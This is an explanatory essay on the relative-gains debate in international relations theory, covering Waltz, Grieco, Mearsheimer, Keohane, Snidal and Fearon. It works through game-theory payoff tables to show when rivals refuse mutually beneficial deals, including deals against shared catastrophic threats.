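# Relative gains and cooperation against shared catastrophic threats

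## What are relative gains, and what makes a threat shared?

In international relations, a state's *absolute gains* are what it gets from a deal compared with having no deal. Its *relative gains* are what it gets compared with what its rival gets. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to state A and 5 to its rival B, and each gets 0 without it. If A signs, its absolute gain is 3, but it ends up 2 behind B. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued over whether governments in A's position care mainly about the 3 or the 2, and so over how often rivals turn down deals that would benefit both. The answer matters for dangers that rivals can hardly handle separately, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or a warming climate.

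A might refuse because B could use the extra 2 to buy warships or to press A harder in the next negotiation. A citizen who fears a richer neighbour can turn to courts and police, but a state has neither. Political scientists use *anarchy* to mean that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. The word does not mean chaos. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists arms control as well as arms races, and tariff truces as well as trade wars, among states under anarchy.

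The *relative-gains weight*, r, is the amount A subtracts from its own payoff for each unit B receives. It ranges from 0, where A ignores B's payoff, to 1, where A cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. A deal that gives A 3 units and B 5 is then worth 3 − 5r to A, which is 3 at r = 0 and −2 at r = 1. A turns the deal down once r passes 0.6.

*Neorealism* is the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power explain most of how states behave. Neorealists expect r to be well above zero between rivals, and Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, included a similar weight in a formula for what states want. *Neoliberal institutionalism*, or neoliberalism, is the theory that repeated dealings and international institutions let self-interested states cooperate despite anarchy. It is unrelated to the economic policy of that name.

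The usual definition of cooperation comes from the neoliberal side. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, separated cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government pursues its own interest and happens to help the others, so none has to change its policies. In cooperation, governments' policies conflict, or might, and they adjust them to one another's preferences. If none tries to adjust, the result is discord. A government can cooperate without a treaty by changing its policy to spare another some harm. The benefits can also be unequal, so a deal in which one side gains 3 and the other 5 counts as cooperation. Keohane also granted that a government seeking high status, which only some can have, may resist a deal that helps others more than itself.

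### Two games and the shadow of the future

Game theorists use small tables of payoffs to describe why cooperation is difficult. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
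| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. So A defects, B defects for the same reason, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3.

Officials have worked through such tables without using the name. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, judged that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, that Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built, and that if both built, the two lines would cancel out at great expense. He concluded that Britain should build. He did not list the case in which neither side built and both kept their money, which is the top left cell of the table.

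Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, and from then on always defects. Over four rounds, A's payoffs are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps cooperating** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| **A defects from the start** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Cheating gives A a better result in the first round but a worse one over the series. How strongly this deters A depends on the *shadow of the future*, meaning how much later rounds count now. If A values each round at a fraction d of the one before, and the game has no fixed end, A does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating whenever d is at least one half. If the last round is known, the threat of punishment fails, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. For neoliberals,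 much of the importance of institutions is that regular meetings and shared information lengthen the shadow of the future and make cheating easier to spot.

The table takes for granted that B is still around, and still strong enough to retaliate, in round two. *['Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point]*

 is the title of a blog post for political science students, and the post (2025) presses this objection: a prisoner's dilemma in which one side can eliminate the other is a different game, because no second round follows.

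The *assurance game* is kinder. Each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to cooperate.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Jervis tells the version that Rousseau made famous, the stag hunt. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. No hunter gains by deserting a partner who stays, but the hunt can still fail simply because the hunters doubt each other. With these payoffs, A should cooperate only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. If cooperating while B defects would be ruinous, for example with a payoff of −7 instead of the 1 in the table, A needs to be 90% sure. Jervis makes the same point with a starving hunter, who may take the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

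### Cheating, burden-sharing and relative gains

Talks between A and B can break down for reasons that look alike from outside but need different remedies. One is fear of cheating, when A would be content with 3 but doubts that B will do its part. Oye traces this doubt to anarchy, in which states cannot give a higher authority final control over their conduct and so cannot guarantee their promises. The remedies are *verification*, or checking that the other party is keeping the agreement, and the threat to stop cooperating.

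Disputes over who gains more can stop a deal even between partners who trust each other completely. Suppose a second draft of the treaty gives A 5 and B 3. Both sides prefer either draft to no treaty, but each prefers a different one. Choosing among mutually beneficial deals that divide the gains differently is the *division problem*. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation must solve this problem before enforcement comes up, because a treaty can always take many forms. A payoff table with only two choices per side doesn't show those forms.

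He also found that a long shadow of the future, which helps prevent cheating, makes the haggling worse. For each year of delay, A loses the 3 it could have had under the worse draft, but winning the better draft brings it 2 more every year. Holding out is foolish if the treaty will run for one year, but may be worth several years of stalemate if it will run for thirty, and B has the same incentive. Fearon's evidence is suggestive at best, as he admits, since nobody can measure well how much governments value the future. But it fits his argument that territorial settlements, which states expect to last, often follow long and damaging standoffs, while governments quickly settle short-lived matters such as a joint intervention in currency markets.

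The relative-gains worry would remain even if B were perfectly honest and the terms were final. A would receive 3 and B would receive 5, and A would fear what B will do with the difference. In negotiations this can sound like haggling, since A demands a bigger share in both cases. An offer that shrinks both payoffs can distinguish the two. A government that only wants more for itself will never swap 3 against 5 for 2 against 1, but a government with r above 0.25 will, because 2 − r is then more than 3 − 5r.

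Fearon sets two conditions for this worry to block a deal that benefits both sides. B must be unable to commit itself not to use its larger gain to extract more from A later, and the two must be unable to divide the gains in a way that leaves their bargaining power unchanged. The second condition is demanding, because if B can hand over 1 of its 5, both end with 4. Fearon therefore suspects that the worry blocks a deal only when something already makes the gains hard to divide. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that one cannot assume they will bargain the difference away. Fearon calls this reply mere assertion. Fearon's case is stronger where the benefits are money or territory, which states can split finely, and weaker where they are knowledge or military skill, which B cannot easily hand back.

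When both conditions hold, the threat to stop cooperating loses its force because the deal has weakened the state that would have to retaliate. The extreme case is a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals without unacceptable losses.

The blog post makes a stronger claim, that the goods states might fight over are always divisible, so every gain in one share is a loss in another. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border. India got less than it wanted, even if goodwill followed. The claim is right about a border but fits badly with a lower risk of disaster, which both sides can enjoy at once. The post's other criticism, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell, is more useful here. A state's concern with relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are,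 so r should be explained rather than treated as a fixed trait.

### Shared, but not equally

A *shared catastrophic threat* is a danger that could do extreme harm to all the parties at once, whichever of them caused it. B's army is not a shared threat, because it endangers A and protects B. A common enemy comes closer, and realists have long accepted that states ally against one. But an enemy can spare one ally or offer it a separate peace, and a virus cannot. It is also hard to withhold protection from a state that doesn't cooperate. In ordinary talks among many states, Fearon notes, a government that holds out for better terms risks the others signing without it. But a government that stays out of a pandemic treaty still benefits if the treaty prevents a pandemic.

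If preventing a shared danger requires every state to join, the states face something like the stag hunt. If the efforts of most states would be enough, each would rather leave the work to the others, and they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Parties can also share a danger without facing it equally. Suppose a catastrophe would cost A 30 and B 50, and a treaty would make it 10 percentage points less likely. The treaty is then worth 3 to A and 5 to B, as in the deal at the start of this section. B gains more because it had more to lose. *Heterogeneous situations with PD, AG, and CG players*, a game theory text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a milder case, an assurance game in which neither player is tempted to leave the work to the other but one has a greater interest in joint cooperation. Jervis gives the historical example of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic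 Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait and see when trouble broke out on the Continent. Austria, with strong powers all around it, could not, and wanted a much tighter system for regulating disputes than Britain would accept.

Governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. If A's advisers think the treaty would cut the risk by 2 points, while B's think 10, the treaty is worth only 0.6 to A, and A has enough reason to refuse at any higher cost, even if its r is zero. Jervis traces such disagreement to two sources, how much people will give up for a bit more security and how threatening they judge the other side to be. American officials who argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb faced the same rival, but opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead made catastrophe nearly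 certain.

Even so, a danger that could destroy both sides should weigh heavily in neorealist theory, which assumes that states want above all to survive. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, summarizes the version of Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, in which states living in anarchy try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals in order to survive. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, contrasted this with Hans Morgenthau's older view that statesmen wanted power for its own sake. Waltz saw power as a possibly useful means, and thought a state can run risks by having too much of it as well as too little.

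Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that realists of Mearsheimer's school, who think states seek as much power as they can get, tacitly treat national survival as an absolute goal and forget that every goal competes with others for scarce resources. A government that trades a little safety for wealth or status might knowingly accept some risk of disaster. Critics of realism can make this argument, but neorealists cannot easily do so. If states want power in order to survive, A gains nothing from being 2 ahead of B in a catastrophe that destroys them both, and a threat to everyone's survival should make them cooperate.

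## Why do neorealists say states turn down deals that benefit both sides, and what do neoliberals reply?

Kenneth Waltz gave the neorealist claim its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that when two insecure states could both gain from a deal, each must also ask who will gain more. If the gains are split two to one, for example, the state with the larger share may use it to try to damage or destroy the other. As long as each fears what the other will do with its added strength, even large gains for both will not bring them to cooperate.

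This can happen even when neither state is hostile, because neither can know what the other will want, or who will govern it, in ten years. Waltz argued that states also worry about becoming dependent on each other. People within one country can specialise because a government keeps order among them. A state that gives up farming and buys its grain abroad comes to depend partly on its suppliers, so states specialise less than would make them richest.

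A government that gave up a gain of 100 to keep its rival from gaining 101 would be behaving very oddly, and Waltz offered no measure of how much weight real governments give to who gains more.

### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco supplied a measure in 1988. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* he called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care about their position chiefly because they want to keep others from getting ahead. He then wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal, U, as:

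U = V − k(W − V)

A deal's value to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. If a deal gives A 3 and B 5, the gap is 2, so U = 3 − 2k for A. At k = 1 the deal is worth 1 and A signs, but at k = 2 it is worth −1 and A refuses. A state that would gain less than its partner refuses once k exceeds V / (W − V), which is 1.5 here.

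| A gains | B gains | A refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 15 | 6.5 |

Doubling both sides' gains doesn't change A's decision, because the gap doubles too. Adding 10 to each side's gain makes the deal much more attractive to A, because the gap stays at 2 while A's own gain grows. The relative-gains weight r expresses k on a different scale, with r = k/(1 + k), so a k of 1.5 is an r of 0.6.

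Grieco expected k to vary. He thought it would be higher when the partner is an old adversary rather than an old ally, when the deal concerns security rather than economics, and when the state's own power has been declining. It should also be higher if the partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities in the same field, and higher still if those capabilities are useful in other fields. A government might therefore accept a payoff of 3 against its partner's 5 in a fishing agreement and refuse the same payoffs in a deal on jet engines. But Grieco insisted that k is above zero even between allies, since nobody can be sure how long an alliance will last.

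The list matters because nobody can observe k directly. Without the list, a neorealist could explain any refusal by saying k must have been high, and any agreement by saying k must have been low.

The formula also describes a less defensive state than the phrase "defensive positionalist" suggests. If A can choose between a deal that gives both sides 4 and one that gives A 3 and B only 1, the even deal is worth 4 to A and the lopsided one 3 + 2k. When k is above 0.5, A prefers the lopsided deal, giving up one unit of its own gain to widen its lead over B. Grieco wrote that gaps in a partner's favour weigh more heavily than gaps in one's own, but the formula uses the same k for both.

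Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found a different mismatch, between Grieco's prose and his formula. In prose, Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if it expects its partners to gain more, however much it would gain itself. The formula is much more permissive. Lieshout takes a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, and sets k at 0.7. The prose rule forbids the deal because the partner gains 35 more. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state signs. Grieco introduced k to represent an extra obstacle to cooperation, but for many values of k the formula allows deals that the prose rule forbids. The smaller the gap, the more deals it allows. Lieshout concluded that the formula does not capture what realists mean. It seems at least as reasonable to keep the formula, in which the rival's gain sometimes decides whether a state signs but often does not,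 and conclude that the prose rule was too strong.

Lieshout also accused Grieco of forgetting the status quo. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Likewise, in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, a driver who swerves lets the other win but still does better than by crashing. The argument goes too far if it means that states accept any deal better than the status quo, because then they would not care about relative gains at all. But it is a sound warning about the baseline. A state should measure both payoffs against what will happen without a deal, and if that is ruin, its own gain from signing is enormous.

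### Mearsheimer's stronger version

Grieco's states want to avoid falling behind. John Mearsheimer's want to get as far ahead as they can. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states.
- Every state has some capacity to hurt others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- The most basic aim of states is to survive.
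- States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

None of these makes states aggressive by itself, and the wish to survive is defensive. Together, Mearsheimer argues, they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as possible, because the strongest state is the safest. As evidence that the fear never quite goes away, he notes that Britain and France, allies of West Germany for almost forty-five years, began to think about the dangers of a united Germany as soon as reunification was in prospect.

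Mearsheimer therefore argues that a state wants to gain from a deal but cares more about doing better than the other side, or at least no worse. Taken literally, this puts r close to 1, and A would refuse a deal that gives it 3 and the other side 5 on almost any issue. But Mearsheimer also says that concern with relative gains can seriously impede cooperation without making it impossible. He says rivals do make deals when the terms roughly match the distribution of power and neither side expects the other to cheat, and gives the Cold War arms control treaties as an example.

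The neorealist argument relies heavily on the assumption that states cannot know each other's intentions, and later theorists have taken that assumption further without using relative gains. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), by James Fearon, models states that arm to deter an attack because they do not know whether others want their territory. The expense of arming makes peace on the present terms less attractive to them, which gives their neighbours more reason to arm as well. The loss in this model comes from spending on weapons rather than from refused deals.

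Mearsheimer argues that institutions can do little about this, since the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves. In his account, NATO was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and the balance of power kept the peace.

### The neoliberal case

The neoliberals whom Grieco and Mearsheimer attacked had already accepted much of realism, unlike earlier liberals. In the 1950s and 1960s Ernst Haas, who studied European integration, thought that western European governments had largely stopped arguing over how to divide the gains from cooperation and were arguing over how to increase them. Quarrels over trade and exchange rates in the 1970s made that view harder to defend. In *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane accepted the realists' premises and argued that their pessimism about cooperation did not follow from them.

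He and Robert Axelrod argued in a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, that cooperation is more likely when the players' interests overlap more, when future payoffs matter more to them (the "shadow of the future") and when there are fewer players. In a large group, cheating is harder to detect and harder to punish without hurting everyone else. They saw the main obstacle as the fear that the other side will break its promise. Axelrod had earlier run computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never score more than its opponent in a match, but it won the tournaments by scoring well with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered their own scores as well as their opponents'.

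Keohane argues that institutions help by bringing the same governments together repeatedly, which makes a reputation for keeping agreements valuable. They also link issues, so that a government that breaks a fishing agreement can expect retaliation over steel. They make new agreements easier to negotiate, and they supply information. In the prisoner's dilemma, A kept its word if it valued each round at 0.5 or more of the one before, assuming B would notice cheating after one round. If B needs three rounds to notice, A collects 4 three times, and the threshold rises to about 0.79. A good inspection system can therefore make a promise credible between governments that would otherwise be too impatient to keep it.

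What the neoliberals had left out, Grieco objected, was the rival's payoff. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma a player looks only at its own score. A program in Axelrod's tournaments could lose to its partner every time without harm, because the partner could not spend its points on an army. Roger Parks made a version of this point in a 1985 letter on Axelrod's work, under the title *What if "Fools Die"?*

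Adding k to the game shows how much the omission matters. Suppose both sides have a k of 1. Joint cooperation still gives each of them 3, since there is no gap. But a successful cheat now gets 4 plus another 3 for being 3 units ahead, for a total of 7. For A to keep cooperating, it must value each round at no less than 0.8 of the one before, where 0.5 was enough without k. Repetition can still support cooperation, but only between more patient governments. Concern about relative gains therefore overlaps with fear of cheating, because a state that is cheated also falls behind.

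Cooperation is harder when the benefits are unequal. Let joint cooperation give A 3 and B 5, and let joint defection still give each of them 2. At k = 1, A values joint cooperation at 3 − 2 = 1 and joint defection at 2, so A prefers that both defect. Inspections won't help, and the threat to end cooperation won't deter A. Grieco worked through an amended prisoner's dilemma of this kind in a second 1988 article. Game theorists call the result *deadlock*.

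### Conditions for the worry

Keohane replied in his 1993 essay *Institutional Theory and the Realist Challenge after the Cold War*. He granted that he "did make a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues", as Mearsheimer quotes him, but did not accept that states always weigh gains the way Grieco says. He expected neorealism to explain much of what governments do when they have little in common and care a great deal about relative gains. He expected that concern to fade when they have a lot to gain together and little reason to fear each other. By then the two sides were arguing about when relative gains matter a lot to states, and no longer about whether they ever matter at all. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell had already modeled the conditions, Snidal using the number of states and Powell the cost of war.

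Mearsheimer thought this came closer to conceding the realist case than to answering it. In 1994 he argued that neither Snidal nor Powell had said anything about institutions, and that both had explained cooperation in familiar realist terms. He also argued against two possible neoliberal defenses. The first was that relative gains matter in military affairs and absolute gains in economic ones. He replied that military power depends heavily on the size of the economy, so a government worried about its security has to watch the division of economic gains too. The second was that a state that cannot be cheated has nothing to fear. He objected that this ignores what an honest rival could do with a larger gain.

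Keohane and Martin (1995) replied to Mearsheimer a few months later in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. They complained that he states his generalisations without conditions and adds the conditions afterwards. For example, he writes that states must be moved mainly by relative gains, but several pages later he accepts that this may not be true when aggressive war is unlikely, such as when each side has nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. He also writes that every state would like to be the strongest military power, but nobody thinks that of Switzerland, and the United States did not try to reach that position between the world wars, although it could have expected to succeed. Keohane and Martin also brought up his 1990 forecasts that NATO might well break up without a Soviet threat and that the European Community was likely to weaken. By 1995 the Community had become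 the European Union and admitted Austria, Finland and Sweden, and NATO was studying how to take in new members.

Keohane and Martin agreed with Mearsheimer that there is no line between economics and security, but drew the opposite conclusion. Realists say that governments that know little about one another must plan for the worst. If an institution gives them better information, they can plan for what is likely instead, so institutions should be useful in security matters as well.

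Neoliberals argue that institutions can also ease concerns about how gains are divided. Some governments refuse a deal because they suspect that the other side will gain more from it. An institution that publishes, say, each ally's military spending can show them that the gains even out over time. When a negotiation has many possible outcomes, an institution can make one stand out, so that each government expects the others to settle on it.

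The argument about information only partly answers Grieco. Good information will reassure a government that wrongly believes its partner is gaining more, but if the partner really is gaining more, it will only confirm the government's suspicion. In that case, an institution that can transfer some of the partner's gain to the government would help.

Their evidence that institutions matter does not come from rivals either. They cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that crews deliberately dumped much less oil because of treaty rules on the kinds of tanks ships may use. They also cite Martin's work on the Falklands War of 1982, when members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina, which the Community made easier by linking them to a dispute over its budget. Outside the Community, Britain got significant help only from the Commonwealth and the United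 States, and the Americans waited until fighting had begun. Both cases suggest that institutions change what governments do, but neither involves a state that feared attack by its partner, so they do not test how institutions work when r is high.

Neorealists and neoliberals have never settled this dispute. Waltz (2000) mocked liberals for wanting to take "the relative out of relative gains" and the politics out of politics. In summer 2026, the journal that had printed Mearsheimer's 1994 article published another by him, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026).

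### Stalemate without rivalry

The division problem can stop a deal even between governments that do not care about rank at all. Stephen Krasner made the case in 1991 in *Global Communications and National Power*, a study of cooperation in several parts of the international communications industry, such as broadcasting and the allocation of radio frequencies. Cheating hardly came up. The governments wanted common arrangements but disagreed over which ones, and Krasner found that power often settled the matter. The usual model is a game that theorists call the battle of the sexes:

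| | B insists on draft 1 | B insists on draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on draft 1** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A insists on draft 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Once the two states have settled on a draft, neither has a reason to break it, because going its own way would bring it nothing. The trouble comes earlier, when A holds out for draft 1, B holds out for draft 2, and both get 0. This happens even when r is zero.

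Mearsheimer counts Krasner's study as evidence that states worry about relative gains. Fearon doubts that it shows this, because the two sides in Krasner's game can disagree over a deal even if each only wants more for itself.

Fearon's finding that patience prolongs haggling comes from a model that can also be used to estimate how long a stalemate might last. Two states each prefer a different draft, and each day they can concede or hold out. Suppose that, compared with no agreement, the worse draft is worth 5 a year to a state and the better draft 6. Both states discount the future by 10% a year, so the extra unit a state gets every year from the better draft is worth 10 today. While a state holds out, it forgoes the 5 a year it could have by conceding. It is indifferent between conceding and holding out only if it thinks the other state gives in at a rate of 50% a year, because 0.5 × 10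 equals the 5 it forgoes by waiting. If both states give in at that rate, someone concedes after one year on average, and the chance of an agreement within the first year is about 63%.

If governments are more patient and discount the future by only 2% a year, the same extra unit a year is worth 50 today, so a state will hold out even if its opponent gives in at a rate of only 10% a year. The average stalemate grows to five years, and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to about 18%.

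These are the slowest outcomes the model allows. In others, there is some chance that one side gives way at once, so the expected wait is shorter. Fearon also assumes that only two drafts exist. When states can propose anything in between, some bargaining models lead to immediate agreement and others to long delay, particularly when neither side knows how badly the other needs the deal. A state can then hold out to prove that it can withstand a delay.

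Trade negotiations look a lot like this. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments ignored the deadlines that negotiators set themselves and made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even that kind of deadline pass more than once while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks governments haggled so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

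He does think institutions are useful here as places to bargain. Past rounds set precedents that make some terms look natural, and a government that wrecks the talks may be blamed for damaging the whole trading system. This fits Keohane and Martin's suggestion that institutions help governments converge on one outcome, but it drops the older idea that institutions exist mainly to catch cheats.

### The evidence from trade

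Both sides looked for evidence in trade among rich democracies, which should be a hard case for neorealism. The United States was a superpower dealing with allies who were unlikely to attack it and whose growth strengthened its alliances, so if relative gains mattered in that trade, they should matter anywhere.

Grieco's 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations* examined how well the United States and the European Community put into practice the codes from the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979. The codes dealt with barriers other than tariffs, such as national technical standards and government purchasing rules. Grieco found that their success depended mainly on how the parties felt about the division of the gains. Fears of cheating did not explain the pattern, although the neoliberal argument implied that the codes should have done worst where governments had such fears.

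A year later, Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* examined three disputes in which Washington worried about Japanese industry. He found that concern about relative gains shaped American policy, while concern about cheating did not. In one dispute, Japan planned to develop a fighter, the FSX, with American firms and base it on the American F-16. Critics in Congress said the project would teach a competitor to build aircraft. The administration reopened the agreement in 1989 and obtained firmer guarantees of work for American firms and tighter limits on technology transfer. In another, the United States pressed Japan to open its government satellite contracts to foreign firms, and Japan agreed in 1990. In the third, American firms asked for public money to catch up with Japan in high-definition television, and the administration refused.

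No government in the three cases walked away from a deal that would have benefited both sides. The FSX went ahead on terms better for the Americans, Japan opened its satellite market, and Washington did little about television despite loud concern. These outcomes look like hard bargaining, which is what Fearon calls them. He argues that a case counts as a relative-gains problem only if someone shows that leaders feared a specific disadvantage because their partner could later use it to threaten them militarily or extort them economically. Mastanduno himself wrote of his cases that "the immediate concern was not military security, but economic well-being". Grieco seems to accept that military fears were not at issue in his.

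A government can worry about a rival's industry for reasons other than rank. Aircraft and electronics become cheaper to make as output grows, so a country that loses sales today will have higher costs and less income later. A finance minister who cared only about his own country's income, not Japan's, would still fight for those sales. Among realists, Grieco counts such motives as realist, but Mearsheimer does not. Mearsheimer sided with Powell, who could not see how a loss in trade talks with Europe would affect America's chances of survival.

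The finding that cheating mattered little is also weaker than it looks. As Fearon points out, governments rarely spend years negotiating agreements they do not expect to be able to enforce. Studies of actual negotiations therefore miss the agreements that nobody attempted because everyone expected cheating. In the negotiations that do take place, governments argue over shares of the gains, which is what Krasner, Grieco and Mastanduno all found.

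*Trading with the Enemy*, Peter Liberman's 1996 article, examines the question in rivals that had good reason to fear each other. It considers Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before Pearl Harbor. Britain and Germany remained major trading partners until the war began, even as they built battleships against each other. The United States kept selling oil and scrap metal to Japan for years after Japan invaded China. It began restricting such exports in 1940 and cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, a few months before the attack.

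The Anglo-German case is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's rule, since the gains from trade helped to pay for both fleets. The American case fits Grieco's list better, since Washington held back the goods a navy could use most directly, and did so when war had become likely. But for most of the time both governments seem to have accepted a rival's gains in order to make their own, perhaps because other countries would have taken over the trade if they had given it up.

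## When do relative gains block an agreement?

Washington sold oil to Japan for years and then stopped, which a constant worry about a rival's gains could not explain. In the early 1990s, political scientists began to work out what makes this worry stronger or weaker, mostly by adding it to game theory models and changing one condition at a time.

### What the weight does to the two games

With the relative-gains weight r, a deal that gives A a payoff of a and B a payoff of b is worth a − r × b to A. Grieco's formula, which in these letters is a − k(b − a), ranks outcomes in the same order. It equals (1 + k)a − kb, and dividing by 1 + k leaves:

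a − [k / (1 + k)] × b

Dividing every payoff by the same positive number does not change which outcome A likes best, so r = k/(1 + k). When k is 1, r is 0.5, and when k is 4, r is 0.8. However large k becomes, r stays below 1. If r were 1 for both states, each would care only about the gap, and they would have no interests in common. Keohane and Martin call it obvious that institutions can do nothing for two such states.

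In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weight changes A's payoffs as follows:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 − 3r | 1 − 4r |
| **A defects** | 4 − r | 2 − 2r |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 + 2r by defecting, which rises from 1 when r is 0 to 3 when r is 1. The punishment for defecting also weakens as r rises. If defecting ends cooperation for good, A gets 2 − 2r instead of 3 − 3r in every later round, a loss of 1 − r.

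A therefore compares a single gain of 1 + 2r with a loss of 1 − r in each round that follows. If A values each round at a fraction d of the one before, all the later rounds together are worth d/(1 − d) times one round today. A keeps its word when

(1 − r) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1 + 2r, or d ≥ (1 + 2r)/(2 + r).

The least d that will sustain cooperation is 0.5 at r = 0, 0.8 at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1, and no real government is patient enough to meet the last of these. Both sides gain equally from cooperation in this game, so the weight r makes cooperation harder only because a government that cheats would gain a lead over the other. Cooperation is still possible at moderate values of r. With yearly rounds, a government that values next year at 0.9 of this year can sustain the bargain until r reaches about 0.73.

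Faster inspection still helps. A government with an r of 0.5 needs a d of at least 0.8 to cooperate. If it values next year at only 0.6 of this year and its partner takes a year to notice cheating, d is 0.6 and cooperation fails. If the partner notices within three months, d for that shorter round is about 0.88, and cooperation holds.

The assurance game starts out friendlier, since A gets 4 if both cooperate and only 3 if it deserts a partner who cooperates. With the weight, those payoffs become 4 − 4r and 3 − r. Deserting is better once 3 − r exceeds 4 − 4r, which happens when r is above 1/3. This is the table at r = 0.5:

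| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Each hunter would rather be the only one to eat rabbit than share a stag, because the other then goes hungry. Smaller weights also make cooperation harder, because A must be more confident that B will cooperate. The required probability rises from 50% at r = 0 to 75% at r = 0.2.

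But repetition can still sustain cooperation in an assurance game that has turned into a prisoner's dilemma. This requires d to be at least (3r − 1)/(1 + r), which is much lower than the threshold for the original prisoner's dilemma unless r is close to 1.

| r | Least d, prisoner's dilemma | Least d, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
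| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, reached the general version of both results. Between two states, the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation and gives realists good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. It matters much less if the states did not start in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A third state

Snidal's best-known finding is that the effect fades further when there are more than two competitors. The deal that gives A 3 and B 5 is a much simpler illustration than Snidal's own model. With only B to worry about, A values the deal at 3 − 5r and refuses once r passes 0.6. Suppose there is also a third state, C, which is not part of the deal and gets nothing from it, so A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of C. If A worries about B and C equally and subtracts r times their average gain of 2.5, the deal is worth 3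 − 2.5r to A. That is still 0.5 at r = 1, so A signs whatever its weight.

Refusing a deal is also more dangerous with three states than with two. If A refuses, B can offer the same terms to C, and A then gets nothing while the others gain 5 and 3, an outcome worth −4r to A. With only two states, a government that refuses a deal can be sure that its rival doesn't get it either.

Governments do use this threat. During the European Community's negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that committed its members to a single market, France and Germany could credibly threaten to set up a free trade area between themselves. Fearon recounts that their leaders raised the idea whenever talks with Britain stalled. Britain was holding out for better terms and had no military fear of its partners, so the case shows only that a refusal is weaker when the others can cooperate without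 the holdout, whatever its motive. Mearsheimer gives the grimmer example of Germany and the Soviet Union, which cooperated against Poland in 1939. Each helped a dangerous rival to grow while growing itself at Poland's expense.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, forecast that fears for security would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He argued that when there are several great powers and alliances shift, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less with one of them, and the resulting quarrel may create an enemy. The forecast depends heavily on there being several great powers that worry one another about equally.

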